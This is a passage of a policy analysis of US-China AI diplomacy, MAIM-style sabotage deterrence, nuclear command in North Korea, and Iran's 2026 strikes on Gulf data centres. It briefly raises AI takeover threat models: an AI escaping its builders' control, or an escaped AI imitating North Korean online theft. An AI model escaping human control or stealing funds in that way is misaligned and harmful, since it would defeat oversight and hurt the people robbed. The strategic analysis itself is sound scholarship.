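The political scientist Erica Lonergan classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), she defines these as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, which may reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She distinguishes them from arms control. The September agreement does not limit what either country may build or change the balance of AI power between them, and it has no means of verification or enforcement.

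Such measures were useful in the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. In 1971 they promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. That agreement is probably the closest precedent for the AI channel, but it was easier to apply because both governments knew what counted as a nuclear detonation.

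A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Aalok Mehta of CSIS predicted that the September summit would produce a hotline, and said its usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it.

Under MAIM, the channel would help most with false alarms. It could stop a government from treating a runaway AI agent or an ordinary fault as the first step in an escalation. It would do little to reveal a secret bid for superintelligence, because a government making one would not report it, and its rival would have to decide whether to believe any denial.

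Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits.

### From Shenzhen to early December

Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to use the next round to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, but warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

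Sharing test methods could make it easier for the American and Chinese governments to agree on a limit based on models' dangerous abilities, because testers in both countries could measure those abilities in the same way. But the two countries could share methods without sharing results, and Bessent did not suggest that either would let the other examine its unreleased models.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. This is much broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither government put it in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.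 The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control but does not mention a military pledge.

The two governments have not explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. They would have to decide which operations count as major and how much a person must do, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out. An officer who spends a few seconds approving each target on a computer's list is involved, but may not be exercising much judgement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's advice unless the two countries define which decisions humans must make.

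The understanding could also affect sabotage. Nobody has said whether a cyberattack on a data centre would count as a major military operation, but if it did, a person would have to approve it, which would make two automated systems less likely to escalate a conflict by themselves.

Trump sounded a little warmer towards safeguards after the meeting. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reported that he said he and Xi both saw some minimal safety measures as positive. Asked what these would be, he said they had not discussed definitions. It is unclear whether officials also held the formal round of the dialogue due by November.

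In early December, American AI companies set deadlines for carrying out a safety accord with the White House, TNOnline's *EUA* reported. By 31 December they are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and by 31 January 2027 they are to set minimum standards for controls in areas such as cyber and biological security. The accord doesn't bind China, but it could give the American government some of the information it would need to run an incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

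### Neither government intends to slow down

On the day of his September talks with Xi, Trump wrote about super intelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said that China's position was the same. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) treated the post as a refusal to negotiate limits on AI development. Trump does not object to every kind of limit, since he called for arms control talks between the United States, Russia and China at the same summit, according to Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

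China's position is less blunt. Xi asks for human control and for competition "within bounds". Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’* reported that, in his opening remarks in Washington, he said the competition should be "a race of catching up with one another", not a wrestling match. The two countries would still be competing under that description, and Lonergan notes that China's latest five-year plan, in which AI is central, calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

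These statements make mutual restraint harder to reach. In the version of Tan's model where each state can wait or race, a state should race if it thinks its rival is more than about 68 per cent likely to race. A Chinese official who heard Trump's remarks, or an American official who read the five-year plan, would probably put the chance higher.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who helped write *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, neither of which is American policy.

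### Red lines and Chinese views of deterrence

Neither the United States nor China appears to have publicly declared a red line for the other's AI development, or a doctrine of sabotaging AI projects that cross one. The nearest American policy is probably "defend forward", which the Pentagon adopted in 2018. Under that policy, the Pentagon's hackers disrupt hostile cyber activity at its source. But it was a response to foreign hacking, and training an AI model is not hacking. Either government may have secret plans for sabotage, but a plan can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it.

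It is hard to say what Chinese strategists think of MAIM. Hendrycks conceded in March 2025 that China was not yet talking in those terms, and Chinese officials in 2026 spoke mainly about control, misuse and fair access. In a 2021 official paper on military AI, China warned that the technology could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Guo said in September that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. A global body would give China many potential allies against American rules, and would be an unlikely place for two superpowers to organise threats against each other.

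After the May summit, Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested that the two countries share experience of managing AI's effects on society, such as youth unemployment. He also thought it might help to discuss American chip exports in separate meetings.

Chinese military thinking fits MAIM in some ways but not others. The Chinese word usually translated as "deterrence", *weishe*, also covers forcing an opponent to do something, so it would easily include a threat to sabotage a project unless its owners stop work. But China's stated policy is to attack only after it is attacked, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike an unfinished project. That policy might not hold China back for long, since China called its 1979 invasion of Vietnam a "self-defensive counterattack" and could describe sabotage in much the same way.

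Lonergan says that China's leaders also see uncontrolled AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule and to international security. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. Roussel and colleagues found that states will pause out of self-interest if they fear losing control enough. If this concern keeps growing, it may encourage more restraint than a threat of sabotage would.

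### Mazarr's restraint, assurance and resilience

RAND researchers Michael Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller have proposed ways to keep an AI race stable without threats of sabotage. Their commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, was published in March 2025, soon after *Superintelligence Strategy*. They object that such threats are "unilateral and coercive", which suggests that the alternatives should be measures both countries would have some reason to accept.

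Mazarr's later paper, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Restraint means each country avoids the steps that would most frighten the other. Assurance means giving the rival reasons to believe it will be safe even if it falls behind. Resilience means an attack on a country's AI industry would do little lasting damage.

The three parts affect different sides of a frightened government's calculation. Suppose, as in the earlier discussion of preventive attack, that American dominance and a major war would each do China 100 units of harm, and that an attack on American AI has a 20 per cent chance of starting the war. The expected harm from attacking is then 20 units. The expected benefit is the amount by which the attack lowers the chance of dominance, multiplied by the harm dominance would do. In this invented example, resilience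 reduces how much an attack lowers the chance of dominance, and assurance reduces the harm dominance would do.

| American measures | Cut in the chance of dominance | Harm from dominance | Expected benefit of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 points | 100 | 30 |
| Some resilience | 25 points | 100 | 25 |
| Some assurance | 30 points | 75 | 22.5 |
| Both | 25 points | 75 | 18.75 |

Only the last row falls below 20. Two modest measures can together prevent an attack that neither would prevent alone, which is a good reason to combine them. Restraint would also help by making dominance less likely.

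MAIM tends to keep both countries ready to attack at short notice. Mazarr's approach would address this by making AI projects less tempting targets and governments less nervous.

The approach assumes that both governments value stability more than a chance of dominance. It also assumes that each can see whether the other is holding back, which is a problem for MAIM too. A false alarm might do less damage than under MAIM, though. A government relying on MAIM may attack a harmless project, whereas one relying on restraint would probably start by speeding up its own work. Failing to notice that a rival has crossed the line could be just as bad under either approach, because the rival would get superintelligence first.

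Hendrycks and Khoja would object that assurances lose their value once one country has a decisive advantage. Resilience doesn't depend on trust, but it makes a project harder to stop, a drawback the table leaves out. If a superintelligence project were close to escaping its builders' control, the rest of the world might want to be able to stop it easily.

So far Washington and Beijing have adopted only the dialogue and the incident channel, which provide a little assurance. They have rejected restraint on development.

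### Riding out a rival's AGI

Frelinger and Mueller's *AGI Rideout Strategy*, published in April 2026, applies an idea from nuclear strategy to AI. To "ride out" a nuclear attack is to absorb the first strike and retaliate afterwards, instead of firing as soon as a warning arrives. A country that can do this doesn't have to act on a doubtful radar signal. For AI, they recommend resilience and stronger defences so that the United States can survive a rival's development of AGI, whichever country gets there first.

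This does not require a red line that rivals can monitor. A country preparing to withstand the danger can build the same defences whether the breakthrough is one year away or five. It also loses much less if its spies are wrong, and has less need to strike first.

Good defences also make a bid for dominance less attractive. If the rival's defences cut the value of winning from 50 times the project's cost to five times, sabotage would deter the builder once it pushed the chance of success below 20 per cent, rather than below 2 per cent. The strategy could therefore strengthen deterrence by denial even though it opposes leaving data centres exposed.

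Riding out AGI mainly assumes that defence can keep up. The evidence on submarines, mobile launchers and decoys suggests that a large nuclear arsenal would survive most foreseeable advances in AI. Power grids, banks and telephone networks may not hold up as well. In early December the American government and the leading AI companies repeated that recent AI discoveries about the encryption now in use did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. Replacing that encryption still takes years, and a country would have to finish before a rival could exploit the weakness. Riding out AGI would require many such projects at once, some against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

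The strategy also assumes the rival keeps control of its own AI. Resilient networks and spare data centres would also help against an escaped system, but they might not be enough against a superintelligence, and the strategy does nothing to delay one. Someone who thinks researchers need ten more years to solve the control problem would prefer an approach that might give them some of that time.

If China and the United States both adopted it, they could end up like two countries with survivable nuclear forces, each with little to gain from attacking first. If only the United States did, China might see it as both ahead in AI and becoming impossible to stop.

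### Demonstrating restraint

MAIM relies on China's fear of an American monopoly on superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026), Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reduce that fear instead. They recommend only modest measures, such as regular diplomacy, because of the commitment problem.

This would help where MAIM leaves a frightened state with little to do except threaten. The proposal assumes that the American government wants to reassure China and can keep American AI companies and its own agencies to the same policy, including after an election. It also assumes that Chinese leaders are undecided enough for evidence to change their minds.

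In 2026 Washington proposed the incident channel and agreed to discuss how to test models, but three days before the Shenzhen meeting the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chip controls can be compatible with reassurance, since a country can want to stay ahead without wanting to dominate, but a Chinese planner might find that distinction hard to believe.

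Reassurance would probably work better alongside preparations to withstand AGI, particularly China's. In the earlier bargaining example, China needed much less confidence in American restraint if there was an even chance that superintelligence would change nothing. Strong Chinese defences could create that chance, so the United States might benefit from letting China feel secure.

Washington could also make its existing promises more informative without giving up much. For example, it could propose putting the Shenzhen understanding on military AI in writing and defining a major military operation.

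## Why does the threat work differently on a state with no frontier AI?

The United States and China each have valuable data centres that the other could damage, but North Korea and Iran have nothing comparable. Kim Sang-bae writes in *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence* that North Korea can't develop cutting-edge models because it lacks advanced chips and doesn't have enough data or electricity. It reportedly uses older server chips, consumer graphics cards and mobile processors for jobs such as analysing reconnaissance images and controlling drones.

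MAIM works by threatening a state's bid for superintelligence, which a state without frontier compute isn't making. Such a state can still attack other countries' data centres, and the victim can't do the same amount of damage in return because the attacker has no frontier data centres of its own.

### What retaliation in kind can destroy

Suppose wrecking a rival's data centres is worth 10 to any attacker, and the victim is certain to retaliate by destroying half of the attacker's AI. An attacker with AI worth 40 would lose 20 to gain 10, so it would hold back. An attacker with AI worth 1 would lose only 0.5, so to deter it the victim would also have to threaten other things it values at more than 9.5 in total, such as missile factories, oil terminals or its leaders' safety.

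An attack looks worthwhile when B is larger than q × (A/2 + T), where B is the gain from the attack, q is the chance of retaliation, A is the value of the attacker's AI, and T is the value of anything else the victim would destroy. If B is 10 and the attacker has an even chance of escaping blame, T has to exceed 19.5 to deter a weak state with AI worth 1. With T at zero, a state with AI worth 40 would only break even, so anonymity weakens deterrence against strong states too.

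If retaliation is certain, the threat to an attacker's AI is enough by itself to deter an attack only if that AI is worth more than 20. China's AI might not be worth that much. China has about a seventh of America's computing power, so if American AI were worth 40 and value depended only on computing power, Chinese AI would be worth less than 6. The real figure is surely higher, because Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Still, China differs from North Korea only in degree, and the United States would probably need other threats to deter either of them.

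The escalation ladder also loses its lower steps. The gentler acts that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, such as corrupting a training run, would hardly hurt a country that trains no important models. The victim would have to start near the top, with threats to things unrelated to AI. A cyberattack on a bank or power station, for example, would look much more like ordinary war and leave less room for warnings and negotiation.

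On the other hand, a state with little AI to lose can threaten sabotage more believably. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a project is in danger if any rival finds the project's risks unacceptable, and North Korea could be that rival. In principle, such states could therefore help deter both superpowers, though few people in Washington or Beijing would want them to.

The illustration probably exaggerates what a weak state would gain. If China delayed American AI by a year, it could use the year to catch up, but North Korea couldn't and would have to benefit from the delay in some other way. North Korean hackers also use foreign AI models to write malware and steal cryptocurrency, according to Kim Sang-bae. Wrecking the data centres that run those models could deprive the hackers of these tools.

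### North Korea and Russia

Foreign governments may fear most that a country with a decisive lead in AI will threaten their survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". How much AI it would take to trample a country depends on whether that country has nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its enemies but not cancel their nuclear deterrents, from a "strategic monopoly", which cancels those too. Their examples of subnuclear weapons include advanced drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure.

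North Korea already faces enemies with far better conventional forces, so AI that widened this gap would change little. It has most to fear from a rival gaining a strategic monopoly. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that it has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and can produce enough material for another 7 to 18 a year. Delaying American AI by two years would therefore give it time to produce material for about 14 to 36 more. But North Korea is building these weapons anyway, and attacking the United States would put them all at risk. Sabotage would make sense only if its leaders expected to lose their deterrent soon and thought an attack would give them enough time to save it.

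Russia is a harder case. Its AI industry is weak, but it has more than 5,000 nuclear warheads and is hardly a "small pariah state". The United States could threaten Russian assets worth far more than 9.5, but carrying out the threat would risk nuclear escalation. Aris (2026), in *North Korea changes constitution to trigger nuclear strike*, contrasts America's readiness to bomb Iran with its reluctance to fight Russia directly. The United States would probably start with sanctions or cyberattacks, both of which Russia has endured for years.

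Russia's nuclear arsenal protects it from punishment but also gives it less reason to attack. An American AI would have to find hundreds of launchers and several submarines before it could disarm Russia, so Russia can wait longer than North Korea to see whether the danger is real. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that Russia might prefer war to a rival's superintelligence, but Russian leaders would first have to lose faith in a very large deterrent.

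### Iran

Subnuclear dominance would be enough to overwhelm Iran, because it has no nuclear weapons. In 2026 the United States and Israel were also bombing Iran, which was a more urgent problem for it than superintelligence. Delaying American AI research by a year would have done little to stop the bombing. Iran had more to gain from making the war more damaging for the United States and its partners, which is a plausible reason for its strikes on data centres in the Gulf.

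A country already under attack is harder to deter with threats of more attacks. Suppose Iran's enemies could threaten assets worth 30 at the start of the war and have since destroyed 25. Losing the remaining 5 would not outweigh a gain of 10 from hitting a data centre. Its enemies could restore some of their leverage by offering to stop their attacks, since Iran would then have something to lose by continuing to fight.

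Perry World House notes that American and Israeli efforts to coerce Iran into negotiating away its nuclear programme had not succeeded by November 2026. Threats may still deter Iran, because it is usually easier to stop a government from doing something new than to make it give up something it has spent decades building, particularly something that might protect it from the next attack.

An Iranian leader worried about American AI might therefore want a nuclear weapon more than a way to sabotage data centres. Aris argues that the war in Ukraine will encourage other countries to seek nuclear weapons, because they have learned from it that the West will not directly attack a country that has them.

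### Groups with no territory

A terrorist group may have no city, army or data centre to threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 when it released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. They fear that AI could help a similar group make a far deadlier weapon, such as an engineered virus.

Most such groups would gain nothing from delaying AI, because they would want to use it. The exception would be a group that saw AI itself as the enemy, which would value destroying a data centre for its own sake and would lose nothing if every other data centre disappeared too.

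Even these groups have something to lose, since their leaders fear arrest or assassination and the groups need money, recruits and somewhere to hide. A government that knows who is responsible can threaten to capture or kill the leaders and cut off what the group needs, but this means little to a member who expects to die in the attack. Governments therefore have to rely mainly on denial, which means keeping dangerous tools away from such groups and making potential targets harder to damage.

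### The "rogue state" label

In the 1990s, American officials called countries such as Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea "rogue states". The State Department replaced the phrase with "states of concern" in 2000, and George W. Bush soon brought it back. The label describes a country's relations with the United States at least as much as how its government makes decisions.

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses a broader term, "rogue actors", for both terrorist groups and small pariah states. It argues that great powers can use threats to restrain each other's intent, but must limit the capabilities of rogue actors instead because they are "less predictable".

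The usual reply is that the governments on such lists want above all to stay in power, so a threat to their survival should deter them. North Korea has had nuclear weapons for 20 years and often threatens to use them, but has never done so. In 1991 Saddam Hussein fired missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia but did not use his chemical weapons. American leaders had warned him not to use them, although it is hard to know how much the warning mattered.

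A leader can be rational and hard to predict. Kim Jong Un makes decisions in secret and with few checks, so outsiders may struggle to guess what he will do. Deterrence can still work, because it depends on him seeing that he would lose more from an attack than he could gain, not on outsiders guessing his every move.

North Korea's conduct looks calculating. *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026), published by 38 North, a website run by the Washington think tank the Stimson Center, describes a long-standing preference for tools that do a lot of damage for their cost. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suggest that an escaped AI might copy North Korea's methods of stealing money online, and a superintelligence would have little reason to copy a government that was merely erratic.

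South Korea's policy also depends on Kim wanting to survive. In 2022 its defence ministry warned that if North Korea tried to use nuclear weapons, its regime would "enter a path of self-destruction" (Whong, 2022). The analyst Ju Hyung Kim recommends convincing Kim that even a limited nuclear strike would fail, partly by giving South Korea spare ports, dispersed aircraft and protected command posts. This advice makes sense only if Kim weighs costs and benefits.

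The wish to survive can also make a leader more dangerous. *Preparing for and countering limited nuclear attacks in East Asia* (Garlauskas, Park and Imai, 2026) concludes that a nuclear-armed enemy losing a war against the United States is more likely to launch a limited nuclear attack than accept defeat, unless something deters it. Suppose a nuclear attack would leave a leader with an 80 per cent chance of losing power. In peacetime, when he would otherwise have a 1 per cent chance, attacking would be absurd. If he is losing a war and would otherwise have a 95 per cent chance, the same attack could look like his best hope.

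A threat to destroy a regime over a damaged data centre could therefore backfire. If Kim believed it, he might conclude that he had nothing left to lose. The threatened loss must be worth more than 9.5 to him, but not so much that he expects his rule to end. The threat must also come with the promise Schelling described, that restraint will bring safety. That promise became harder to believe after American and Israeli strikes killed much of Iran's leadership in 2026.

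There is a strong case for limiting terrorists' capabilities and a weaker one for limiting those of states. Limiting states' capabilities is still sensible insurance because deterrence can fail against anyone, but it did not stop North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Limiting North Korea's access to AI could also conflict with MAIM, which needs security that stops terrorists but not rival states. North Korea has some of the world's most successful hackers, so security that lets Chinese spies in would probably let North Korean ones in too.

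### How few launchers North Korea has

A disarming first strike would become possible against small arsenals long before it became possible against large ones. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) reports that North Korea has at least ten intercontinental missiles that carry only nuclear warheads. In the earlier example of a country with 300 launchers, an attacker needed about a 99.8 per cent chance of destroying each launcher to have an even chance of destroying them all. With ten launchers, it would need only about 93 per cent.

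Missile defence helps the attacker further. If the United States fired four of its 44 interceptors at each of ten incoming missiles, and each interceptor had the 55 per cent chance of success that Pimpale assumes, it would have about a 66 per cent chance of stopping all ten even without a first strike. If it first attacked the launchers, with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance that no missile got through would rise to about 96 per cent, though decoys would reduce both figures.

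That would still leave Seoul and Tokyo exposed. North Korea has more than 200 launchers for its shorter-range missiles, some of which carry nuclear warheads. Even with a 93 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance of destroying all 200 is less than one in a million. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) lists finding every mobile launcher as one of the main obstacles to using AI for a disarming strike. A president willing to risk South Korea and Japan would face much better odds than one who was not, and Kim can't be sure which he faces.

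### Dispersal, delegation and early use

North Korea's best protection is to move its launchers out of their bases. 38 North considers them highly survivable once they reach hiding places in the field. In 1991 Iraq's mobile launchers survived a dedicated American-led hunt in fairly open desert, and the Houthis in Yemen later kept theirs through years of air attacks. The United States and Israel appear to have had more success against Iran's launchers. North Korea has no good alternative at sea, because its submarines are too noisy to evade American and South Korean forces in wartime.

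The launchers have to leave before the attack arrives, so a nervous government will want to send them out early in a crisis. This could look to its enemies like preparation for an attack. South Korea's "Kill Chain" plan calls for striking North Korean missiles and command centres if an attack seems imminent, so North Korea could set off a pre-emptive strike by moving its launchers to protect them.

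Dispersal also makes it harder for Kim to control his weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) points out that units hiding in remote areas may lose contact with the capital and be unable to retaliate. If only Kim can order a launch, killing him might disable the whole arsenal.

38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes five ways he could deal with this:

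- Automatic: Kim prepares an order that goes to military commanders if he fears an attack is about to remove him.
- Devolution: a named successor takes over.
- Delegation: Kim decides to launch, and officers choose some of the details.
- Pre-delegation: officers may launch on their own under agreed conditions, such as losing contact with him.
- Hybrid: Kim gives officers authority over short-range weapons and keeps control of long-range ones.

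Choosing a successor and giving officers authority to launch each reduce one danger but add another. The successor might become a rival, or might save himself after Kim's death instead of retaliating. A frightened officer might mistake a broken radio for the start of a nuclear war.

North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 came closest to the automatic model. If an enemy attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. The law also allows a pre-emptive nuclear strike if an attack on the leadership looks imminent, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*. Experts told Reuters that the law reflected Kim's fear of a "decapitation" strike (Smith, 2022, *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea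 nuclear law*).

The constitution that North Korea revised in March 2026 and published online in November goes a little further in its wording. Article 89 allows Kim to delegate the use of nuclear weapons to the state's nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War calls this North Korea's first mention of delegation, but according to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), it probably just publicises existing plans. Kim's appointees run the organisation, so the article does not by itself let officers in the field launch nuclear weapons. The provision for automatic retaliation dates from 2022, although some news reports in May presented it as new too.

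The 2022 law is good evidence of how a small nuclear power reacts when it fears a disarming attack, but it is weak evidence about AI because South Korea's precision missiles were the more obvious cause. Better AI would make the same problem worse by extracting more information from satellite images. In Financial Express' *What is North Korea's new Constitution amendment on 'automatic' nuclear response*, the historian Andrei Lankov calls the killing of Iran's leaders a "wake-up call" for North Korea and thinks satellite surveillance will be its biggest fear. Israel reportedly tracked Iranian leaders through hacked traffic cameras. Pyongyang has few cameras and a closed internal network, so its technological backwardness gives Kim some protection against that kind of tracking.

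All these measures can make a crisis more dangerous. The 38 North analysts think an enemy may not believe that an automatic system would work in wartime. Kim might then feel he had to use his weapons early or lose them. If he also believed a new American AI could find his launchers, he would be less confident that waiting was safe.

AI might tempt the leader of a state without frontier models to automate nuclear retaliation more fully. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop* that an automated launch system can make a nuclear threat more credible, because a leader who gives up some control can't easily back down. This would not require frontier compute, since the Soviet Union built Perimeter, its semi-automated launch system, with 1980s computers. But a false alarm would be much more dangerous without someone to question it, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

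North Korea may have time to choose safer measures. Perry World House argues that armed forces take years to absorb AI. North Korea could use those years to build decoys and better hiding places, which would give Kim less reason to delegate launch authority or fire early. The danger is greatest if he thinks a secret breakthrough has already happened.

### Patrons

Most of the AI race models discussed earlier involve two states that both have some chance of winning. A state with no chance can try to sabotage the leader or strengthen its own defences, but it can also rely on a stronger ally.

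When the Soviet Union collapsed, North Korea lost an ally that had reliably supplied spare parts and expertise for its conventional forces. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, North Korea's defence factories went from running at 50 per cent of capacity in the mid-1980s to about 20 per cent in 1991, as the economy declined. The country then neglected its conventional forces and concentrated on nuclear weapons, which give it some protection even if its allies abandon it.

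North Korea now has two patrons, China and Russia. The Cipher Brief's *Pyongyang's Bet* notes that it has historically depended on China for its economic survival. It signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia in 2024. Han calls the treaty a de facto military alliance and thinks China sees the North Korean arsenal as a useful counterweight to American influence. Russia has also supplied air defences and electronic warfare equipment, according to an international monitoring report that Kim Sang-bae cites. These could help North Korea protect its launchers.

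China is North Korea's patron and, unlike the United States, could threaten to cut off trade that Kim values at much more than 9.5. Doing so would carry far less risk of nuclear war than an American attack. But China might gain from a delay in American AI, so it could be tempted to let North Korea cause one. The United States might even suspect China of ordering North Korea's attack.

That suspicion could itself restrain China. If the United States held China responsible for North Korean sabotage, China's own data centres would be at risk of retaliation in kind, so China would have a reason to control its client. This assumes that China can control North Korea, which has often ignored Chinese wishes about its nuclear programme. The suspicion could also lead the United States to attack China for sabotage that China had tried to prevent.

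Iran has weaker protection. Its 2025 partnership treaty with Russia does not promise mutual defence, so its partners can provide trade and equipment without having to defend it. They would also lose less by abandoning Iran if it launched a reckless attack. Russia needs no patron to protect it, but it relies heavily on trade with China, so Beijing might have more influence over its choices than Washington does.

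A terrorist group without territory may still be deterred through a government that shelters or arms it. That government has cities and leaders its enemies can threaten, if they can prove the connection. In a 2022 law, North Korea promised not to share nuclear weapons or technology with other countries, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. North Korea's earlier help with Syria's reactor is a reason to doubt that promise, and the law contains no comparable promise about AI.

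## What did Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres achieve?

Iran has no frontier compute, but in 2026 it repeatedly attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. This is the clearest case so far of a state without such compute using force against another country's computing infrastructure. The attacks did lasting damage and made Gulf AI projects look riskier, but there is little sign that they made the United States stop bombing Iran.

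### Why American companies built in the Gulf

Gulf governments have energy, land and large state investment funds, and they want to depend less on oil. Washington wanted them to buy American technology instead of Chinese. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, and got access to Nvidia's advanced chips in return. Its largest project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an AI firm controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, is leading the project. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco are partners in the first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE.

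The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are due to open in 2026. By the earlier rule of about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, they could power roughly 200,000 H100s, enough to train the illustrative frontier model in under three weeks. The full 5 gigawatts could power about five million, slightly more than the Institute for Progress thinks China can draw on in 2026.

Little of this existed when the war began. The Middle East has about 3 per cent of the world's operating data-centre capacity, according to figures from the property consultancy Knight Frank, cited by the Iranian news agency Mehr. In August 2026 the region had 1.6 gigawatts running and 13.8 gigawatts planned. Iran hit ordinary cloud data centres, where banks, shops and government departments rent computers and storage.

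### The attacks and the threats

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones attacked sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Amazon said drones "directly struck" two data centres in the UAE, and a drone that landed near a data centre in Bahrain damaged it, according to WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Reports that Iran hit three data centres that day count the near miss in Bahrain as a hit.

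On 11 March a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah. The centre held salary records for the Iranian army and the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects Iran's regime. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that the strike disrupted military pay. Goldman writes in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* that the United States attacked one of Iran's data centres, presumably this one.

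The same day, a news outlet linked to the Guards published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. Six belonged to IBM, five each to Amazon and Microsoft, four to Google, and three each to Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir.

On 31 March the Guards named companies, rather than buildings, as targets. They said they would destroy one of the companies' facilities for every further assassination in Iran, and told people within a kilometre of those facilities to leave. TNW's *Iran's Revolutionary Guards just named 18 US tech firms as military targets* (2026) gives the number as 18 in its headline, as most reports do, but the article lists 19 companies, including G42, which isn't American.

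Three days later Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a general in the Guards, published a video that used satellite images of Stargate UAE. He threatened to attack the site if Donald Trump carried out a threat to bomb Iran's power and desalination plants, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026). The data centre is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The data centre's location had not been public, but two people confirmed it to Reuters. Iran, which has no frontier AI, apparently found a data centre of that size without difficulty.

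A truce took effect on 8 April. Also in April, a second group of Amazon's buildings in Bahrain stopped operating, which took the company's whole Bahrain region offline. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but fighting resumed in July. On 21 July the Guards said that their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) noted that nobody could verify this at the time. Goldman later reported that satellite images showed extensive damage at the site, though some of it may have dated from earlier attacks. The missiles probably disrupted few customers, because the region had been offline since April.

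Goldman's date of 30 April for the first attack on the Bahrain site can't be right, because Amazon described damage there in the first days of March. The Strategist's *Cloud to ground* (2026), published on 10 March, confirms that the first strikes were on 1 March. Goldman's count of at least five data centres attacked by Iran and the United States is more plausible. It fits two in the UAE, two in Bahrain and one in Tehran, if the July missiles hit a site that Iran had already damaged.

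Data centres also came under attack in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Mehr describes satellite images that show roof damage and repairs at two data centres linked to Yandex, a large Russian internet company.

### Lost services and lost data

The damage looked temporary at first. Amazon described a localised power problem, then said repairs would take at least a day, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. Small Wars Journal reports that the strikes disrupted banking, payment and ride-hailing services across the Gulf for more than 24 hours. The effects were mostly local, though, and software faults at Amazon have caused much wider outages.

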